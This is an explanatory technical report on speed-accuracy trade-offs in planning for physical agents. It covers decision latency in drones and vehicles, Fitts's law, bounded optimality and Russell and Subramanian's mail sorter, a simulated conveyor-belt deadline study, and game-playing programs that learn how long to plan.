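# Speed-accuracy trade-offs in planning for agents that act in the physical world

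## What a speed-accuracy trade-off is and why planning takes time

A speed-accuracy trade-off exists when taking less time to act makes errors more likely. Psychologists study it in people, and engineers face it in any machine that has to act while its surroundings change. A drone dodging thrown balls, for example, has to handle it within a fraction of a second. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, fitted a two-kilogram drone with an automotive radar and threw balls at it, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 metres per second. About 75 milliseconds pass between the first detection of a ball and the command to swerve, and the swerve takes another 0.33 seconds. At the highest closing speed, the gap between ball and drone shrinks by almost six metres in that time.

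The drone dodged the ball in all 20 indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres. Its task was easy in one respect, because it only had to get out of the way. A robot that crosses a city or works beside people needs much more planning, which means choosing actions by computing their likely consequences before acting. More planning tends to produce better actions but takes longer. Do limits on computation therefore force an agent in the physical world to choose between speed and reliability, however capable it is? And what happens to the errors it had no time to find?

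In this report, decision latency is the time from the observation behind a decision to the moment the chosen action can start. (Mandaokar and Rinner use the term for a narrower interval, from the first track of the ball to the trigger for the swerve, which had a median of 61 milliseconds.) The world keeps changing during this time. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, a safety test for robots in a simulated city, describe an agent that sees a clear path and reasons for several seconds. By the time it sets off, a pedestrian has stepped into the way. The agent has acted on a stale observation, one that no longer matches the world when the agent carries out the resulting action.

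An agent may act before it has detected and corrected a mistake in its beliefs or plan, which can be called an unresolved error. Stale observations can cause these errors, as can faulty sensor readings and flaws in the plan that another second of computing would have exposed. An agent that plans for less time acts on fresher observations but has checked its plan less.

### Evidence, movement and computation

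Haste causes errors for at least three different reasons, and faster computers help with only some of them.

One reason is that evidence takes time to arrive. A single reading from a noisy sensor may be far off, and averaging several gives a better estimate. If the errors in the readings are independent, halving the error takes four times as many readings. Psychologists explain many human choices in a similar way. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (Schach, Gottwald and Braun, 2018) reviews models in which the brain adds up noisy evidence for each possible response until the total for one of them reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes answers slower but more accurate. A camera also needs several frames to estimate how fast a ball is moving, however fast the processor is. The drone's designers avoided some of this wait by using radar, which measures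 speed along the line of sight directly, so their software has a usable velocity from the first frame.

Movement is another source of error. A hand that moves fast towards a small button tends to miss it, even when its owner knows exactly where the button is. The psychologist Paul Fitts measured this in 1954 by having people tap back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus. His result, now known as Fitts's law, is

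MT = a + b log₂(2D/W)

where MT is the average movement time, D the distance to the centre of the target and W the target's width. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device, and researchers estimate them from data. Suppose that a is 50 milliseconds and b is 150 milliseconds (round numbers for illustration). A target 2 centimetres wide at a distance of 16 centimetres gives 2D/W = 16, whose logarithm is 4, so the movement takes 650 milliseconds. If the target is half as wide, the logarithm rises to 5 and the time to 800 milliseconds. Each halving of the permitted error costs the same additional time. The usual explanation is that a movement consists of a quick, rough approach followed by a slower correction, and a small target needs more of the correction.

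Computation takes time even if the agent sees and moves perfectly. Xu and colleagues give their agent 16 actions to choose from at each step, which makes just over a million possible five-step sequences. A program that checks a thousand sequences per second would need more than 17 minutes to check them all. Good planning programs avoid most of this work by discarding bad sequences early, although hardness results in computer science suggest that no shortcut works for every planning problem. Remembering can also take time. Patel, Acerbi and Pouget (2020), in *Dynamic allocation of limited memory resources in reinforcement learning*, describe an agent that observes its situation without error but remembers only imprecisely how good each action is. It can consult its memory several times and average the results, and they assume that each independent consultation takes additional time. They leave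 the resulting speed-accuracy trade-off for later work, but their set-up shows that it can arise without any noise from the outside world.

When a real robot hits something after a hurried decision, it is hard to tell whether its sensors, motors or planner had too little time. An experiment on computation therefore has to keep the time for sensing and movement constant.

### A pointing task with a limit on planning time

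Schach and colleagues came close to doing this with human subjects. Ten people used the handle of a robotic device to move a cursor towards one of four round targets. The targets were a centimetre across and 15 centimetres from the starting point, and neighbouring targets overlapped. All four were visible from the start. After a second, a tone sounded and one target lit up, and the subject had to start moving within a time limit. The handle's position 300 milliseconds after the movement began counted as the answer. Distance, target width and movement time were therefore the same in every trial, so Fitts's law cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

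The experimenters varied how much time subjects had to plan. In the slow condition, subjects had up to 300 milliseconds to start moving. In the fast condition, each person had an individual limit between 190 and 220 milliseconds, set so that they would be too late in about a fifth of the trials. The experimenters also varied how predictable the target was. In some blocks all four targets were equally likely, while in others either the leftmost or the rightmost came up most often, and subjects knew beforehand which target would be most common. The two time limits and three distributions made six conditions of 500 trials each. In separate blocks, subjects had a single known target and a full second to prepare, so the experimenters could measure how much each person's hand movements scattered when there was nothing to choose.

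When the targets were equally likely, subjects started after 154 milliseconds on average in the fast condition and after 202 milliseconds in the slow one. In the fast condition, their endpoints scattered more widely and they hit the target less often. Their peak speed was also about 4 per cent higher, which might have caused these differences, so the experimenters compared only movements with similar peak speeds and found that the difference in scatter remained.

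Even when hurried, the subjects nearly always knew which target was lit, so their errors probably did not come from a shortage of evidence about the target. In a calculation that counted only which target a subject was aiming at, and left out the movements that missed all four, the responses carried 1.91 bits of information in the fast condition and 1.95 in the slow one, out of a possible 2. The hurried subjects aimed less precisely, which fits a plan that was not yet finished. The study does not fully separate planning from perception, because reaction time includes the time it takes to see the light. It also had only ten subjects, who had to repeat 18 per cent of their trials because they had started too late. But it is fairly direct evidence that more planning time improves accuracy even when movement time stays fixed.

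Schach and colleagues also asked how good the subjects were, given how little time they had. Their model is an agent that maximises

E[V(w,a)] − (1/β) I(W;A)

Here V(w,a) is the chance of a hit if the agent aims at point a while target w is lit. I(W;A), measured in bits, is how closely the aim depends on the target. An agent that always aims at the same spot has an I(W;A) of zero and needs no planning. The number β sets how heavily the model penalizes each bit. If β is very large, the penalty is almost zero and the agent aims perfectly, and if it is near zero, the agent falls back on habit. By a related measure, based on where the hand landed, subjects processed 1.42 bits in the fast condition and 1.56 in the slow one. On average they reached over 90 per cent of the hit rate that the model allows for that amount of information, so most of their errors came from the limit on information and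 few from using the time badly.

In the predictable blocks, where one target came up more often than the others, subjects did part of the planning before the light came on. They hit about as many targets as before while processing only 1.0 to 1.1 bits, and their aim was tightest for the frequent target.

### When to stop planning

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s, against classical economics, that people and organisations cannot compute the best possible choice and instead look for one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. In computer science, a boundedly rational agent is one that decides on the best action it can find given its computational limitations, as the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* puts it in its section *Computational Limits*. In the late 1980s Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term anytime algorithm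 for a procedure that the agent can stop at any moment and still get an answer, which tends to improve the longer the procedure runs. To decide when to stop, the agent can use the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the action from computing further, minus what the agent loses by the delay. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) cites earlier work on this quantity by Eric Horvitz in 1987 and by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. An agent meets a stricter standard, bounded optimality, if it runs the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment, with computing time counted. Researchers have proved which programs meet this standard for some simple machines.

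A toy model shows how the value of computation behaves. It describes no real robot, and the numbers are invented. Let the quality of a plan after t seconds of computing be 1 − exp(−t/T), so that it starts at 0 and approaches 1, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. T is a measure of how slow the computer is. Let each second of delay cost c, in the same units as quality. The agent wants the largest possible value of

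1 − exp(−t/T) − ct

One more second of planning is worth having as long as quality rises faster than c. The rate of improvement is (1/T) exp(−t/T). Setting it equal to c gives the best moment to stop,

t = T ln(1/(cT))

and the quality of the plan at that moment is exactly 1 − cT. If cT is 1 or more, the agent should not plan at all and should act at once.

| Situation | T | c | Best planning time | Quality of the plan |
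|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 s | 0.05 per s | 4.6 s | 0.90 |
| Computer twice as fast | 1 s | 0.05 per s | 3.0 s | 0.95 |
| Computer and world both twice as fast | 1 s | 0.10 per s | 2.3 s | 0.90 |

The faster computer lets the agent plan for a shorter time and still end up with a better plan. When the world speeds up too, the quality drops back to where it was, because it depends only on the product cT. If a robot's owner uses a new processor to make it drive twice as fast, the robot may be no more reliable than before. As long as there is any penalty for delay, the agent in this model does best to stop planning while the plan still contains some errors, so the quality never reaches 1. Planning for too long is worse than leaving those errors in. At the starting values, the penalty for delay equals the value of the whole plan after about 20 seconds.

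Real problems differ from the toy problem in ways that mostly make the choice harder. *Computational Limits* has a graph of the same shape, and notes that quality typically improves in jumps and that the penalty for waiting is rarely a straight line, since it often depends on a deadline the agent may not know. The agent also does not know T. It would have to predict how much another second of planning will improve its plan before doing that planning.

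Making that prediction takes computing time too. Lin treats the choice between thinking and acting as another planning problem, in which the agent at every step either follows its current plan or spends the step improving it. Solving this larger problem exactly is at most polynomially harder than solving the original one, which means that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the original work. But the extra work still takes time, so the agent would have to decide how much time to spend deciding, and so on without end. Lin avoids this regress with a rough rule: the agent assumes that it will think for only one more round, and estimates how much that round will help from how much the last one did.

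The rule often worked well in tests on a grid with simulated winds. In one test world, thinking or acting at the starting point carried about ten times the penalty it did elsewhere, and the agent moved off early and did most of its thinking where the penalty was lower. A fixed schedule that allowed thinking only at the start did very badly in that world.

### How thinking time becomes distance

For a moving agent the cost of delay is easy to measure, because it comes in metres. A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

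d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop, where t is the decision latency. The first term is the ground it covers before the brakes come on and the second is the braking itself. Take a speed of 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 10 metres. With a latency of 0.1 seconds the vehicle needs 11 metres in all, and with a latency of 5.8 seconds it needs 68. The longer figure is realistic for some current systems: Xu and colleagues measured a response time of 5.8 seconds for Fable, a model made by Anthropic, at a medium setting for reasoning effort. If only 11 metres are free, the slower planner has to go slower as well. Solving the equation for v gives about 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walk.

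The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still and that the vehicle holds its speed while it computes. An agent can instead stop to plan, which removes its own motion from the calculation. But cars and people can still move towards it, and a drone has to use power to stay in the air while it waits.

The braking term also shows where the point of no return lies, which is the moment after which no available action can prevent a given harm. In the example above, a vehicle that can only brake reaches it 10 metres from the wall. This distance depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes, and on whether there is room to swerve, but not on how fast the vehicle plans. The decision latency determines how much farther back the vehicle must have seen the wall, which is one metre for the fast planner and 58 metres for the slow one. An agent that discovers an error before the point of no return loses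 some time or comfort, but if it discovers the error a moment later, it can no longer prevent the harm.

Mandaokar and Rinner calculate a similar boundary for their drone. The critical distance is

d_crit = R_sum + v_c (t_lat + t_evade)

where R_sum is the combined radius of drone and ball (0.8 metres), v_c the closing speed, t_lat the time from first detection to command and t_evade the time the drone needs to move aside. At the highest speed they measured this comes to about 6.7 metres. The boundary is a cautious one. A drone that reacts inside it may still escape, but the calculation no longer guarantees that it will.

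Only about 1.1 of those 6.7 metres are due to latency, and the rest are due to the time the drone's body takes to respond. The body also limits a drone's maximum safe speed more than latency does. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* analysed this speed for robots among fixed obstacles, and *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extended the analysis to include the time a quadrotor needs to tilt before it can push itself sideways. Mandaokar and Rinner compare cameras for a drone that can see two metres ahead and accelerate at 10 metres per second squared. A camera with a delay of 26 milliseconds allows a safe speed of 3.38 metres per second. Cutting the delay by almost three quarters, to 7 milliseconds, raises that speed by 3 per cent, to 3.49. With a delay of 5.8 seconds, the same formula gives 0.31 metres per second. Whether the trade-off matters therefore depends a good deal on how the planning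 time compares with the time the body needs to move. When computation takes much less time than movement, speeding it up further gains almost nothing.

Before the point of no return, an agent should try to stay in a recoverable state, meaning one from which at least one known course of action still avoids lasting harm. Misjudging its planning time does less damage if the agent has a way back, as two more of Lin's test worlds illustrate. In both, wind carried the agent along while it was thinking. In the first, the wind mostly blew away from the goal, into a region that was hard to leave. Thinking for one to three rounds at the start, and not again after that, came close to the best possible result. Lin's more elaborate rule did well in many runs, but occasionally the agent thought for too long, drifted into unfamiliar places, had to think again there and got stuck. In the second world, Lin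 added a wind along the top edge that led back towards the goal, and the rule performed much better.

Designers often prepare a fallback action in advance, a simple action such as braking that the agent takes when planning fails or runs late. The drone does something similar. Its controller makes up to twelve attempts, plus one for each obstacle, to find an acceleration that satisfies all the safety conditions. If none succeeds, it sends the last result as the best available, with a failsafe landing as a backup. Like any other action, a fallback has to begin before the point of no return, so its delay matters too.

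Another way to shorten the latency is to do the computing earlier. A learned policy is a function trained to map observations to actions quickly, without search when the agent has to act. The work is done during training, much as the subjects in the pointing experiment had prepared for the likely target, but the agent may face a situation that the training did not cover. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Many VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in one computation. The robot can carry out one chunk while the network prepares the next, but the images used to compute a chunk are most out of date when the robot reaches its last movements.

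A machine can also combine a slow planner with a reactive layer, which is a fast, simple controller that keeps acting while the planner computes. In the braking example, a reactive layer that stops for obstacles within 0.1 seconds would let the vehicle travel at 10 metres per second with 11 metres of clear space ahead, while the planner takes 5.8 seconds to choose a route. This works as long as the reactive layer detects the danger and stopping is the right response.

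## A mail-sorting machine that must beat a deadline

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) worked out which program a designer should install in one simple kind of machine, given that planning takes time. Their example is a mail sorter that reads the zip code on each letter and has to send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. A recognition program that runs longer reads more codes correctly, but an answer after the deadline is worth nothing.

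### Four standards of rationality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given everything it has observed so far. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Russell and Subramanian reject perfect rationality as a standard for physical machines because a machine has to compute which action is best, and it can carry out only a finite number of instructions before the next observation arrives. Perfect rationality allows no time for computing, so even a faster machine would not meet the standard.

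They make an exception for trivial environments, so a fast enough machine might still do some tasks perfectly. Their argument applies wherever the best action takes longer to compute than the situation allows. For example, they claim without proof that no possible program could play perfect tournament chess on a personal computer.

According to Russell and Subramanian, AI research had mostly studied a weaker standard, which they call calculative rationality. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started computing. A chess program of this kind would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In a tournament it would lose on time, because its search doesn't account for the clock.

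An agent with metalevel rationality accounts for the time and other resources that computing uses. For each decision, it picks the best combination of computation and action, for instance by estimating the value of computation. But choosing what to compute is often harder than the original decision, and it leads to the regress that Lin stopped with a rough rule.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress because the designer compares whole programs before the agent starts work. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Since that number is finite, at least one of them must have the best expected score in chess tournaments. That program is bounded-optimal for that computer, although nobody knows which one it is.

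### How to score a program

The formal definition uses five pieces.

| Symbol | Name | In the mail sorter |
|---|---|---|
| f | Agent function: the action for every possible history of observations | Which bin to choose at each instant, if any |
| l | Agent program | The recognition software |
| M | Machine that runs the program | The chip |
| E | Environment: its states, how actions change them and what the agent observes | The letter feeder and the bins |
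| U | Utility of a whole history of states | How well the machine sorted the mail |

Running the program l on the machine M produces an agent function, written Agent(l, M). It specifies what the agent does at every instant, including the instants when it does nothing because the program is still computing. Two programs that give the same answers at different speeds therefore have different agent functions and may get different scores. The slower one is also more likely to act on an outdated observation.

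The value of a program is the utility of the history it leads to:

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

Here effects(f, E) is the sequence of states that follows when an agent with the function f acts in E. A designer who is unsure about the environment can average V over the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities. The definitions of perfect rationality and bounded optimality then differ only in what the designer may choose from:

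f_opt = the f with the highest V(f, E), out of all agent functions

l_opt = the l with the highest V(l, M, E), out of all programs that M can run

The search for f_opt includes functions that no program on M could produce in time. Russell and Subramanian use Feasible(M) to mean the set of functions that some program on M does produce. This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, since a function is computable if some program eventually returns the right answer. A faster machine can make more functions feasible, but f_opt may still not be among them.

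### Sorting letters against the clock

The mail sorter has a set of recognition programs, which Russell and Subramanian call rules. Each has a running time t and a quality q, the chance that it reads the code correctly. The machine can run several rules one after another on the same letter. When the deadline arrives, it uses the answer of the best rule that has finished. If none has finished, it can send the letter to a reject bin, which takes no computing time. In the examples below, rejected letters have a value of zero, the same as letters sent to the wrong bin.

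Suppose the designer can choose from three rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. If the deadline is always 6 seconds, the designer should install only the 5-second rule. If it is always 8 seconds, the 7-second rule is best. Russell and Subramanian prove that under any known deadline the machine can do no better than run the most accurate rule that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by c, the best program is the single rule with the highest q − ct, where q is the rule's quality and t is its running time in seconds.

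A random deadline makes sequences useful. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The value of a sequence is the sum of each answer's quality multiplied by the chance that the deadline comes while that answer is the best one available. Take the 2-second rule followed by the 5-second rule. There is a 0.2 probability that the deadline comes in the first 2 seconds, before the machine has an answer. There is a 0.5 probability that it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, when the best answer has quality 0.2, and a 0.3 probability that it comes after both rules have finished, when the best answer has quality 0.5. The value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

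Russell and Subramanian use these numbers to explain the formula, but the 5-second rule alone also scores 0.25. The table therefore includes a variant in which the 2-second rule has a quality of 0.3.

| Program | Value if the 2-second rule has quality 0.2 | Value if it has quality 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.25 | 0.30 |
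| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.21 | 0.28 |

In the variant, the sequence beats every single rule by at least a fifth. Adding the 7-second rule at the end would gain nothing, because it would finish after 14 seconds. The quick rule helps because its quality per second, q/t, is now higher than the slow rule's. Running it first provides an answer while the slow rule is computing, but delays the slow rule. If the deadline is equally likely at every moment and both rules can finish before the last possible deadline, the gain outweighs the loss when the quick rule has the higher q/t. In the original example, q/t is 0.1 for all three rules, so the gain and the loss cancel. Extra computing often brings diminishing returns, and in those cases it helps to produce a quick answer before a careful one.

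Russell and Subramanian tested this in a simulated sorter with 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. The time scale was arbitrary. A network that ran for t seconds read a fraction 1 − exp(−0.9t) of the codes correctly, or 59 per cent after one second, 93 per cent after three and 99 per cent after five. Overall performance peaked at about six letters per minute for both the best sequence and the best single network. At that rate, the sequence did about 7 per cent better than the single network on the same hardware.

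Simple rules of thumb for choosing a network did worse. A network chosen to finish in 90 per cent of cases performed poorly when letters came every three seconds or less, and one chosen to finish in half the cases performed poorly when letters were more than five seconds apart. In another test, the intervals between letters became more variable but still averaged 20 seconds. The sequence's performance hardly changed, and it did better than the best single network.

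The designer can compute the best sequence in advance. At least one best sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality, so only sequences in that order need to be considered, but 40 networks still allow about a trillion of them. Russell and Subramanian use dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequences from the best shorter ones. The amount of computation grows in proportion to n²L, where n is the number of rules and L is their total running time. For the 40 networks, n²L is about 1.3 million.

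### Why an unknown deadline costs a factor of four

This calculation requires the probability of every possible deadline, which a designer may not have. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some fixed number k, the program does at least as well on a machine k times as fast as any other program does on the original machine. This must hold in the worst case for all environments above some level of complexity. The definition ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists often do when they compare algorithms, so it guarantees little if k is enormous.

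They then build a program that meets this standard whatever the deadline is. It starts with a very short time limit and keeps doubling it, each time running the best program for that limit. When the deadline arrives, the machine uses the best answer it has. The schedule comes from Russell and Zilberstein's *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991). In the simple case, where the best program is run for each limit, this program needs a machine four times as fast to guarantee a result at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline.

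The factor of four follows from adding up the running times. If the runs last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, they finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the deadline comes just before 15 seconds, the 8-second run is lost and the longest completed run took 4 seconds. A designer who knew the deadline could have installed a program that ran for almost 15 seconds, or almost 3.75 times as long. When the deadline comes just before the end of a later run, the ratio is closer to 4, because about half the time goes to the unfinished run, about a quarter to the longest completed run, and about a quarter to the runs before it.

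Changing the schedule does not improve the worst-case ratio. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the ratio is at most b²/(b − 1), according to *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021). This bound is 4 for b = 2, and 4.5 for both b = 1.5 and b = 3. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that no schedule has a worst case better than 4 and that, under mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve 4.

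With the three original mail-sorting rules, the universal program runs the 2-second rule twice, because it is the best choice for limits of both 2 and 4 seconds, and then runs the 7-second rule. On the original machine the 7-second rule finishes after 11 seconds, too late for any deadline between 0 and 10 seconds. The program scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best program. On a machine four times as fast, the same rule finishes after 2.75 seconds and the score rises to 0.55. A program designed for the faster machine and these deadlines would score 0.58, so not knowing the deadline now lowers the score by only 0.03. But if the owner also feeds in letters four times as fast, the score falls back to 0.16.

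### What the theorems leave out

The proofs show that a best program exists, and that a designer can compute it, for machines that run sequences of rules on separate letters. They assume that each letter is a random draw from the same mail, wherever the machine sent the last one, so the worst mistake affects only one letter. A vehicle that hits a wall does not get a fresh start at its next decision. The general definition could include such harm, because U rates whole histories, but the theorems about sequences do not cover it. They add up the scores of separate letters, so good results on many letters can make up for an error on one.

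The arrival of the next letter also signals the random deadline to the machine, which can still act on its best answer immediately, so the simulated sorter never jams. Russell and Subramanian set aside the case in which the deadline passes without warning. A warning helps a vehicle only if it comes while the vehicle still has time to act.

The sorting model also assumes that all letters are equally hard to read and that the designer knows each rule's quality and running time. Russell and Subramanian relax the second assumption slightly by letting the designer learn the rules from training examples. If each learned rule is within ε of the best possible rule with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is off by at most ε_q, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε_q. But this learning happens outside the agent. An agent that keeps learning while it works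 may have no lasting best program, a problem they leave open. They also expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when designers can choose from a wider range of programs.

### A conveyor belt with a 400-millisecond deadline

A sorting machine may do badly because it decides too late or because it decides wrongly, and its total score does not distinguish the two. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures these two causes separately in a simulated factory. Parts pass a camera on a belt that moves at one metre per second, and 400 milliseconds later they reach a diverter that can remove them. If no decision has arrived by then, the part goes through. The machine loses 100 points for each defective part it lets through and 20 for each good part it rejects, with smaller penalties for other outcomes.

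Shin and colleagues tested two controllers separately. One was a script that knew the true condition of every part and followed a fixed table. The other was a small neural network, trained to imitate the script, that read a one-sentence description of each part. Shin and colleagues added the same delays, from 0 to 600 milliseconds, to the answers of both. Delay doesn't change the script's decisions, so the increase in its loss measures the effect of time. The difference in loss between the script and the network at equal delay measures the effect of decision quality. Each combination ran for ten episodes of 500 parts. In a further set of runs, the belt waited for every decision.

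| Added delay | Script's cost per part, belt moving | Network's cost per part, belt moving | Network's cost per part, belt waiting | Parts per minute with the network, belt waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 148.7 |
| 380 ms | 0.03 | 7.52 | 0.88 | 76.5 |
| 600 ms | 7.52 | 7.52 | 0.90 | 59.8 |

Without added delay, the whole loss came from decision quality. The network let through 11.2 per cent of the defective parts and lost 0.84 points per part more than the script (the table's figures are rounded). With 600 milliseconds of added delay, every answer from both controllers was late and every part passed. The whole loss, about 7.5 points per part, then came from lateness, so a better network would not have helped. The network was already too late at an added delay of 380 milliseconds, because its own computing time and the simulator's 20-millisecond time steps pushed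 its answers past the deadline.

An average delay below the deadline is not enough either. When the script's delay varied randomly by up to 50 milliseconds around 360, it was late for 30 per cent of the parts and lost 2.06 points per part. With an added delay of 340 milliseconds, the network was late for 7.3 per cent of the parts when four simulations ran at once on the same computer, but for only 0.2 per cent when Shin and colleagues reran it with one simulation at a time.

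They used the same method in a first-person shooting game, where a late decision leaves the previous action running and usually does less harm than on the belt. On one computer, lateness lowered the share of shots that hit by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions lowered it by another 6.3 to 8.6. On another computer, which kept pace with the game almost perfectly, the loss from lateness disappeared, but worse decisions still lowered the share by 5.6 points. Retraining the network on situations from its own play reduced the loss from bad decisions on both computers but could not reduce the loss from lateness.

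Neither controller on the belt used the added delay to improve its answer. The experiment therefore measures how much lateness and bad decisions each hurt performance, but not how much extra computing would improve accuracy. It is also a simulation that uses text descriptions instead of camera images.

Stopping the belt for every decision kept the network's cost per part almost constant, but the line handled far fewer parts. A moving belt handled 249.7 parts per minute, while a belt that stopped handled 148.7 with no added delay and 59.8 with a delay of 600 milliseconds. Much of the drop came from stopping and starting the belt. The two stop-and-go figures are close to what one would expect if each part took 0.4 seconds, plus any added delay, to reach the diverter before the next could start.

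Whether stopping the belt is worthwhile depends on the value of a handled part, which Shin and colleagues did not include in the cost. At a delay of 600 milliseconds, the factory does better to stop and wait for each decision if a part is worth less than about 9.6 points. Above that value, it does better to keep the belt moving, even though every defective part gets through.

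## Game players that learn how long to plan

Every letter in the mail sorter was equally hard to read, so the designer could choose one program in advance and leave it running. In most games, though, some decisions need far more thought than others. A good speed-chess player makes the obvious moves at once and saves time for the difficult positions. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained programs to divide their planning time in a similar way in five games. Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake keep moving while the program plans. In Hex and Go, the position stays the same while the program plans, but its clock runs down.

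### Playing while planning

In standard reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the game pauses until the program has chosen its next action. Muppidi and colleagues removed this pause. Their games advance one frame at regular intervals, using whatever action the program has submitted by then. If it has submitted nothing, the game uses a default action, usually doing nothing. In an earlier, 2019 version of this set-up, the program always took exactly one frame to decide. Muppidi and colleagues let it choose how many frames to spend on each decision, and they call the problem variable-delay real-time reinforcement learning.

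The program has three parts. A fast learned policy can supply an action on every frame, because it needs only about 2 milliseconds and a frame lasts 111 milliseconds at nine frames per second. A slower planner searches for a better action in the background. A small neural network, the gate, uses the current state to set k, the number of frames the planner will run.

Suppose the gate picks k = 4. The planner starts searching while the fast policy plays the next three frames. On the fourth frame, the program plays the planner's action and the gate picks again. If the gate picks k = 1, the program plays the planner's action straight away, after a short search. The planner examines 32 possible continuations per frame, so it examines 32 when k is 1 and 128 when k is 4. The average computation per frame is the same in both cases, and the gate only decides whether to use it for several short searches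 or one long one.

### How tree search improves a move

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search in the form made famous by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The search builds a tree of possible sequences of moves, with the current position at the root. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not examined yet. A neural network estimates how good that position is, and the search adds the estimate to the running average of every move along the way. When time is up, the program plays the move it tried most often from the root.

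At each position on the way down, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c π(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, and π(a) is the probability that the network gave it before any search. N is the number of simulations that have passed through this position, N(a) is the number that tried move a, and c sets how much the search explores. In an example with c = 1, a position has had 16 simulations so far. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 11 times with an average of 0.5, so its value is 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.7. Move B had a probability of 0.3, and two tries averaged 0.4, so its value is 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.8. The next simulation therefore tries B, although A has the better average, because B's average is based on only two tries.

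More simulations generally give better moves, with diminishing returns. In Go on a small board, a player with 64 simulations per move scored 0.71 against one with 32, where 0.5 would mean they were evenly matched. A player with 96 scored 0.60 against one with 64.

### Planning for the moment when the plan arrives

When k is 4, the fast policy makes three moves before the planned one. A search for the best move in the original position would therefore rely on an outdated observation. Pac-Man may have passed the junction where the planned turn made sense, and a Tetris piece may have fallen past the gap it was meant to fill.

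The planner avoids this by first simulating the k − 1 moves the fast policy will make, then searching for the best action from the resulting state. It can predict those moves because the fast policy always plays its top-rated action, and the planner can run the same network inside its simulation. Muppidi and colleagues also built a version of Tetris in which the search simulated the piece just falling during the wait, although the program was still steering it. For their main results, they used the version in which the simulated moves match the actual ones.

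This approach only works if the planner can predict exactly how the game will respond, and Muppidi and colleagues list the need for a perfect simulator as a limitation. A robot has no perfect simulator of the people around it. It can extrapolate where a pedestrian will be in half a second, but that extrapolation becomes less reliable the longer the robot plans.

### What the gate learned

Muppidi and colleagues trained the planner first, froze it, and then trained the gate by reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards. The gate receives the game state, some of the planner network's internal features and the network's estimate of how well the game is going. If the gate picks k at time t, the expected value of that choice is the average of

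r(t) + γ r(t+1) + … + γᵏ⁻¹ r(t+k−1) + γᵏ V(s(t+k))

where r is the reward on each frame, V(s(t+k)) is the value of the state in which the gate will choose again, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. In Pac-Man and Tetris γ was 0.99, so four frames of delay reduce the last term by only 4 per cent. Thinking is expensive mainly because it changes s(t+k): by then the ghosts may be closer or the piece lower. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty per second, as in the toy model of the first section, because the gate learns the cost of delay from what happens in the game.

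In the two board games, each simulation uses one tick of the player's clock. Muppidi and colleagues tested clocks of 300 to 4,100 ticks, and when the clock ran out, the fast policy played the rest of the game. They compared the gate with every fixed budget and with a random choice of budget. In the board games, they also compared it with two rules of thumb, a greedy one that always searches as much as it can and one that does most of its searching in the middle of the game.

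| Game | Best fixed budget (simulations per planned move) | Best rule of thumb | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 (96) | – | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 (96) | – | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 (32) | – | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 (128) | 0.46 (greedy) | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 (64) | 0.50 (mid-game) | 0.59 |

The first three rows give average game scores over 100 episodes, and the last two give results in head-to-head play. The gate did better in all five games, but the only large gain in score was in Tetris, at 65 per cent. The gains in Pac-Man and Snake were about 10 per cent and may be smaller. In separate runs that tested which inputs the gate relied on, the unaltered gate scored 2,246 in Pac-Man and 15.18 in Snake, only 4.5 and 2 per cent above the best fixed budgets. It scored 44.0 in Tetris, so the gain there persisted.

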